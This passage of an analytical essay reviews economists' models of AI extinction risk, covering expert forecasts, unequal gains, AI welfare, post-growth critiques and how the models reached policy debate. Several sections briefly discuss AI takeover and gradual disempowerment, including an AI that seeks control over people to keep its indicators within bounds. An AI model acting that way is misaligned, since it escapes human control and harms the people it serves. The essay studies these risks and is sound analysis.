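| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers support Jones's premise that the best and worst outcomes go together, at least as a description of what experts believe. They give less support to the size of the hazard he assumes. A 10 percent chance by 2100 is about 0.14 percent a year, a seventh of the lower figure Jones tried, and that 10 percent includes disasters that most people would survive. At 0.14 percent, Jones's first planner with γ = 2 would run the AI for 23 years instead of 4.5.

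Medians also hide disagreement, and they are the wrong average for this purpose. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 1 percent and the tenth puts it at 91 percent. The median is 1 percent, but a planner who trusts all ten equally should use the mean, which is 10 percent. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the mean was above 10 percent and higher than the median. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38 percent of the computer scientists in a large survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

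Growiec and Prettner mention a further weakness of online forecasts. Forecasters on Metaculus compete for points, but none would be alive to lose them if humanity died out, so they risk nothing by predicting survival. The site's mean forecast in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly so by 2100, with AI responsible for about three of those five percentage points.

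A model could treat opinion as opinion, as Guerreiro and colleagues do when they let developers and society hold different beliefs about the same product and look for rules that work despite the disagreement. They have no evidence about which belief is closer to the truth. For extinction, such evidence would have to come from the kind of experiment that could inform p₄.

### Risk that depends on what people build

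In most of the growth models, the planner chooses how much AI to use and when, but can't choose between kinds of AI. Yet many AI safety proposals are about which kind to build. O'Neill and colleagues favour "tool AI", specialised systems that people use for particular problems, over agents that make decisions for themselves. They point to a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting on it.

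To include the choice between AI designs, a modeller needs to give the planner several designs, each with its own growth rate and hazard. Suppose Jones's first planner, with γ = 2, can choose between two invented designs: an agent that brings 10 percent growth and a hazard of 2 percent a year, and a tool that brings 5 percent growth and a hazard of 0.5 percent a year. The planner rejects the agent, as in Jones's own results, and would reject AI altogether if the agent were the only option. With the tool available, the planner runs it for nine years, which raises consumption by 57 percent at a 4 percent existential risk.

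Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, does model a choice between research paths. He finds a motive to put more resources into a harmful path instead of spreading them out, and he finds that liability after the event often works better than restrictions beforehand. Liability, which Tan also proposes, is harder to apply to extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that they ignored choices about how people use a technology, and that faster adoption may be best if rules can prevent misuse.

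In their account of takeover, Growiec and Prettner expect companies that keep people in charge to lose customers to companies that don't, so the safer design might not last. If they are right, keeping the tool in the example would require legal protection as well as a planner who prefers it.

### Losing control without dying

Competition of this kind could also take control away from people gradually, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies respond to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines fill those roles, people may lose influence even if no AI rebels. Growiec and Prettner cite a related scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, a "production web" of companies that trade with one another and no longer serve human needs.

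Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as doom, but their welfare calculations treat doom as extinction. That matters. Consider again the single gamble in which today's life has a utility of 6 and limitless wealth has a utility of 7:

| If the gamble fails | Utility | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 14% |
| People live half as well as today | 3 | 25% |
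| People live slightly worse than today | 5 | 50% |
| People live on in a state as bad as limitless wealth is good | −7 | 7% |

It is hard to know which row applies. A model that measures welfare by consumption would put people who are rich and powerless near 7. Ruan objects that consumption, total utility and survival leave most of a good life unspecified, and would add health, agency, relationships and meaning. But Ruan deliberately gives no equations, so the theory doesn't yet show how much extinction risk any of these would justify.

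Ruan also raises a problem for the numbers economists do have. Jones infers the value of life from what people choose to pay for safety. If AI systems shape people's wants while serving them, their choices become weaker evidence of what is good for them, and this would happen in the same future the models try to value.

Acemoglu and Lensman combine every kind of harm in one damage term and subtract it from output unit for unit. In a footnote, they accept Jones's point that this may not suit existential risk. It also doesn't suit a lasting loss of democracy, which could happen while output rises.

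The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about that. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies by economic size will become authoritarian by 2040. At least four of the world's ten largest economies would then be authoritarian, up from two now. This change would not necessarily be permanent, so it would not necessarily be existential. But the experts think it is more likely than an AI catastrophe by 2100. The growth models have no variable for who holds power, and they would need one, along with some account of how easily people could win power back.

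### Who gains and who bears the risk

Extinction would kill everybody, while the profits from AI may go to a few people. Jones points out that people with different incomes would choose differently, but assumes in each calculation that everybody's consumption grows at the same rate. Relaxing that assumption changes the results substantially.

Suppose everyone starts with the same consumption and AI raises the average tenfold. In one case everyone shares the gain. In the other, one person in ten gets all of it and consumes 91 times as much as before, while the rest stay where they were. With Jones's utility functions, the highest acceptable risks of extinction are:

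| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, if everyone shares the gain | 28% | 13% |
| Planner, if a tenth of people get it all | 7% | 1.6% |
| Somebody in the lucky tenth | 43% | 14% |
| Anybody else | 0 | 0 |

Average consumption is the same in both cases. A planner who looked only at the average would accept eight times too much risk when γ is 2. If the lucky tenth own the AI companies, the people who decide have the most reason to go ahead.

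Redistribution could change the answer, because a credible promise to share the wealth would make a larger risk acceptable to everybody. But people would have to take the risk before collecting their share, and by then the owners might be very hard to tax. Jones asks, without answering, whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, which would at least raise money before the danger arrives.

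The division between countries is similar. O'Neill and colleagues observe that much of the precarious work of preparing data for AI takes place in poorer countries, while a few companies in rich ones keep most of the value. Growiec and Prettner conclude that large parts of the population might suffer even under an AI that cares about human welfare in general, but they calculate their limits on risk for one representative person.

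### The welfare of AI systems

Growiec and Prettner describe their perspective as "human-centric", and the same is true of Jones's. If AI systems can have good or bad lives, the sums change. In the gamble between today's life and limitless wealth with γ = 2, let a be the total welfare of all AI systems, divided by the number of people now alive. Assume the systems exist whether or not humanity survives the gamble. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is then

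(1 + a) ÷ 7

If a is 0, the limit is the familiar 14 percent. If a is 1, the limit doubles to 29 percent. If a is −1, the planner should refuse AI even if it poses no danger to people, because the machines' suffering cancels the whole human gain. a could be large in either direction, since developers can copy software cheaply and run it on all the hardware they have.

Nobody knows whether *a* differs from zero. Ruan does not assume that present AI systems are conscious, and would revise the theory if credible evidence appeared. Ruan cites two 2026 papers by Perrier on welfare economics after AGI, which treat AI systems as possible subjects of welfare as well as tools and strategic actors. The extinction models have no term for AI welfare. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to begin, but it sets *a* to exactly zero, and an economist who adopts the total view for people needs a reason to do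 that.

### Growth as the wrong goal

O'Neill and colleagues have a more basic objection. They are ecological economists of the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. They think an economy that aims at endless growth is itself misaligned with human wellbeing, so the AI it produces will be misaligned too. An AI that learned to pursue growth without limit might treat people as one more resource.

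Their alternative is satisficing, which means meeting several needs adequately without pushing any single measure to an extreme. They would guide AI by economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram with a floor of basic human needs and a ceiling of environmental limits. They would also cap data centres' energy use and either turn AI companies into non-profits or replace them with an international laboratory like CERN.

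Part of this fits easily into the existing models. Post-growth economists believe that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, which corresponds to a high γ in Jones's model. At γ = 5, even limitless wealth would justify only a 4 percent risk of extinction for someone at the American average. Taking the profit out of AI should also slow the race, for the same reason that sharing the prize does in Tan's model.

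The claim about what AI would learn is weaker. Companies train their systems on particular tasks, not to maximise GDP, and software need not have the same goals as the economy in which it is written. The Doughnut also has the problem of incomplete contracts, because it is a list of indicators, and an AI required to keep them all within bounds could neglect whatever the list omits. The AI might also seek control over anything that could push an indicator out of bounds, including people. Satisficing would help in the two-good example, because an AI with enough of the first good would stop taking from the second, unless it had a reason to make more certain of meeting its target.

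O'Neill and colleagues argue that the risks would probably be much lower in a post-growth economy, but they don't estimate how much lower. They suggest testing AI scenarios in ecological models of the whole economy, which track social and environmental conditions that other models of AI leave out.

### What a simple model can isolate

Jones has a good answer to much of this. According to SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute, the first paper began as back-of-the-envelope arithmetic done out of curiosity. Its stated aim is to show the economic forces at work, since an exact answer would depend on quantities that nobody can measure precisely. A model that included everything this section lists as missing would contain a dozen more guesses, and readers could no longer tell which of them had produced the result.

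The defence holds for the direction of an effect but not for its size. Jones found that a planner with γ = 2 accepts less risk than one with log utility, and that is still true when a tenth of the population gets all the gains. But the acceptable risk fell from 13 to 1.6 percent in the same example.

The case for leaving something out of a model is weaker still when the paper gives advice. Growiec and Prettner say that a more general model would add complexity without changing their main insights. But their call for an immediate and substantial increase in safety spending depends directly on the link between spending and risk, which their model omits.

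Isolating one trade-off also requires that its parts can vary independently. Jones holds growth at 10 percent while varying the hazard, which produces the table's contrast between running the AI for 40 years and never switching it on. But by Jones's own argument, growth and the hazard rise together. If fast growth requires people to hand over control, as Growiec and Prettner believe, AI that brings 10 percent growth at very low risk may not be available.

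## How the models reached policy discussion

Jones has suggested that the United States spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI safety, and Growiec and Prettner want a large, immediate increase in such spending. Officials have clearly listened to economists who model extinction, but there is little evidence that they have cited this work, borrowed a number or an idea from it, or changed a decision because of it.

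### Talks at the IMF and the Federal Reserve

Jones gave many of the talks on these models to policy audiences. After the Princeton lecture in May 2023, he presented the trade-off between growth and extinction risk at the IMF in January 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in September and Stanford's Hoover Institution in October. Jones (2025) also raised catastrophic risk in slides for the Public Affairs Council, an association for people who handle companies' relations with government.

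At the IMF, Jones called the choice the "Oppenheimer question". Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that the chance was very small. In the San Francisco talk, transcribed as *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) asks how small the risk would have to be to accept it in return for growth of 10 percent a year.

He told the San Francisco audience that a planner with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. He would never take that gamble himself, so he concluded that log utility didn't describe his preferences. He put the highest acceptable risk at 2 percent when γ is 2 and 0.5 percent when γ is 3. His 2023 paper gives higher limits for a similar gamble, 4.9 and 1.9 percent.

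Jones's policy advice became firmer during the year. In the January slides he asked whether the world was "massively underinvesting" in safety and whether governments should tax AI chips. By September he was answering yes to both, and he proposed spending $100 billion a year on safety and setting the chip tax at "10X" instead of 10 percent. The tax would slow development and pay for safety research, and inspectors could check that countries were collecting it. He thought China might agree to tax its own chips because it also wants to avoid killing everyone. By the 2026 interview his minimum for safety spending had roughly tripled.

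A San Francisco Fed official opened the event by saying that the speakers' views were not necessarily the bank's, so the talk shows that the bank was willing to listen but not that it agreed.

Jones took one important number, the $10 million value of a life, from American agencies, so officials who reject his conclusion can't easily reject that figure. Their better objection is that nobody knows even roughly how many deaths AI safety spending would prevent, whereas engineers can estimate this for a crash barrier.

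In 2025, academic economists took up the subject at their own event, an NBER conference on transformative AI at Stanford that included Jones's spending paper. The paper then became a chapter of the NBER volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*. No chapter title in the volume from the 2017 Toronto conference had mentioned extinction or catastrophe, so economists had at least become more willing to discuss them.

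### Extinction on a Federal Reserve chart

An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas comes closest to borrowing an idea from the models. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (June 2025), Wynne and Derr plotted American GDP per person since 1870 and added scenarios up to 2050. According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, one line shoots up to limitless abundance and another, labelled extinction, falls to zero. The path Moneywise calls realistic adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would make people roughly 8 percent richer after 25 years than they would otherwise be.

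Sean Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objected that neither extreme line comes from "a model, a regression, or even a spreadsheet". He is right, but an extinction model wouldn't have improved them, because Jones also assumes the hazard, and output after extinction is zero by definition. A model could instead have shown how likely the falling line would have to be before the rising one stopped being worth the risk.

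The chart treats extinction as one possible path for the economy, as Jones does. The idea may not have come from Jones, though, since people were pairing limitless abundance with extinction long before economists modelled the choice.

### "We Must Act Now"

Economists made their most prominent joint appeal about AI on July 13, 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek, and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed the appeal by that date, including 16 Nobel laureates.

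The statement has four sentences:

- AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.
- It could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.
- It could bring "risks, including large-scale job displacement", as well as large gains in living standards.
- Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must study these changes and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

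The statement names only one risk, job displacement. The full text, reprinted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), never mentions extinction or catastrophe. The word "including" allows for both, so people could sign whether they feared extinction or thought the idea absurd.

Axios attributes the broad agreement to this vagueness. The signatories, who numbered nearly 2,000 within days, included Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson on the right, and Tyler Cowen, who had demanded a formal model of AI doom. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog* that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed too, and his accompanying comment in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) was about markets leaving most citizens behind.

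The argument that followed was also about work and growth. John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Acemoglu replied that AI companies were in effect trying to displace people from meaningful work, which made steering urgent. Cochrane's example is a good one for harms that a society can notice and correct, but much weaker for extinction, which the statement gave him no reason to discuss.

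The appeal reached Congress. The website of Ted Lieu, a member of the House of Representatives, carries Guggenheim's newsletter *AI's economic reckoning*, which presents the statement as a call to address AI's social and economic effects. This is evidence that a congressional office noticed the economists, but not that it noticed the extinction models.

Two months later, after the warning from current and former Anthropic employees, the public argument was about extinction itself. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gathered its scholars' responses in *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* The title's two questions roughly match the two quantities Jones has to assume in the spending model: how large the risk is if nobody acts, and how much action would reduce it. Economists can contribute more on the second, because they can study how well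 governments have regulated other dangerous technologies.

Gan borrowed from the policy debate for these models, since the White House accord and the proposed ceiling on monthly risk both came first. The models could also have influenced policy, because officials may use an argument without saying where they found it.

### How weak links could speed up the danger

Jones returned to the subject in 2026 with *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, where economists write for readers outside their own specialities. Its main argument is about weak links, another name for the bottlenecks in the 2017 growth paper. Weak links slow the benefits of AI, but they may also speed up the risks, because an attacker needs to damage only one.

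The essay's simple model, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, can show how lopsided this is. Let s be the share of the economy that depends on some group of tasks, and x their productivity compared with today. If workers and machines stay where they are, total output becomes

1 ÷ (s/x + 1 − s)

times its present level. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. For a group of tasks of that size, the formula gives:

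| Productivity of the tasks | Total output |
|---|---|
| Rises without limit | +2% |
| Doubles | +1% |
| Falls by half | −2% |
| Falls by 90% | −15% |
| Falls by 99% | −66% |
| Falls to zero | −100% |

Perfecting these tasks would have a barely noticeable effect on the economy, but destroying them would stop it. The losses in the last rows are exaggerated, because people would move workers and improvise substitutes. Even so, the table shows why an AI that is superb at software engineering might add little to growth but do great harm if somebody used it to hack the financial system, which is one of Jones's examples. His other example, an attack on a virology laboratory, could kill people directly.

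Neither example requires an AI with goals of its own. In the introduction to the journal version, Jones lists cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous weapons as catastrophic risks. He describes these risks as more speculative than the effects on jobs and inequality, but says they deserve to be taken seriously. In his February 2026 slides for a talk with the same title, he divides existential risk into misuse by "bad actors" and "alien intelligence", meaning AI systems that people can no longer control, and repeats the case for spending $100 billion a year.

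Readers may easily miss the part of the argument about catastrophe. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the journal's managing editor, covers the slow growth and the possible gains in health but doesn't mention catastrophe.

### Economists inside Anthropic

Jones was working for Anthropic by the time the essay appeared. According to his author's note in a Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), the company approached him when the essay was already in proof. He went on leave from Stanford and the NBER and became a paid Anthropic employee on June 30, 2026. Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia and leads Anthropic's economic studies of transformative AI. In his Bank of England keynote that June, *Transformative AI* (Korinek 2026), he listed the Anthropic Institute among his affiliations and said that the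 views were his own.

Their first joint paper there, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), came out in September. It traces what would happen to the American economy by 2030 if AI took over different amounts of cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The paper makes assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. In its model, displaced workers take time to find other jobs.

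| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Korinek and colleagues describe these as scenarios rather than predictions and give them no probabilities. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply something close to the substantial scenario. None of the three scenarios includes catastrophe. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks first among the forces they omit and add that such forces could matter in every scenario.

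A simple version would not be hard to add. Suppose the gain in GDP is permanent but grows no further, everyone shares it equally, and AI carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. With Jones's utility functions, the highest acceptable risk is about 0.3 percent in the modest scenario and 1.3 percent in the substantial one, whether γ is 1 (log utility) or 2. In the extreme scenario, it is 4.5 percent with γ = 1 and 3.9 percent with γ = 2. The choice of γ, which dominated Jones's earlier results, hardly matters here because the two utility functions differ much only when people become several times richer.

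Who receives the gain matters far more. In the extreme scenario, workers get 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger, so their total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. All the extra income goes to owners of capital. People who live on wages would gain nothing on average, so they would have no reason to accept any risk of extinction unless the government shared the proceeds. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income.

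Anthropic's message to governments has a similar emphasis. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) says economists' models range from modest growth to a doubling of output with collapsing wages, and identifies sharing the gains as the central challenge. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), co-founder Jack Clark said policymakers "should get ready to spend" because very fast growth would bring in enough tax revenue to support workers. The forum essay *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* urges economists to ask which risk their research addresses, and the scenarios paper addresses unemployment and inequality.

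Jones and Korinek now have a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells AI and competes in the race that other economists are modelling, and a heavy tax on chips would raise its costs. It could influence its economists by encouraging them to work on some questions and not others, even if it never censored them. Readers who know who pays an economist can be more sceptical of the conclusions, but they can't tell which papers the economist decided not to write.

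The omission of catastrophe is weak evidence of such influence. Long before either economist joined the company, Jones had left extinction out of his 2017 growth paper with Aghion, and Korinek had given it little space in his survey of growth models. It is also unclear which way any pressure would go. An AI company might prefer its economists to talk about prosperity, but the cynics Duncan Weldon mentioned would expect it to welcome warnings of extinction.

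Economists have good reason to work inside AI developers. The extinction models lack evidence about how dangerous AI is and how much safety work reduces the danger. A developer can observe what outsiders can't, such as how often safeguards fail and what extra safety research achieves. An economist there can also advise the people who decide how quickly to proceed, without having to persuade a government first.

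The scenarios paper makes little use of that position. Korinek and colleagues point out that researchers could measure every parameter behind their scenarios, such as the share of firms using AI or the time a displaced worker needs to find a job. Comparable measurements for catastrophic risk would be more valuable, because academics can study jobs without Anthropic's help. Jones could also continue to argue publicly for a chip tax large enough to slow every laboratory, including his current employer.
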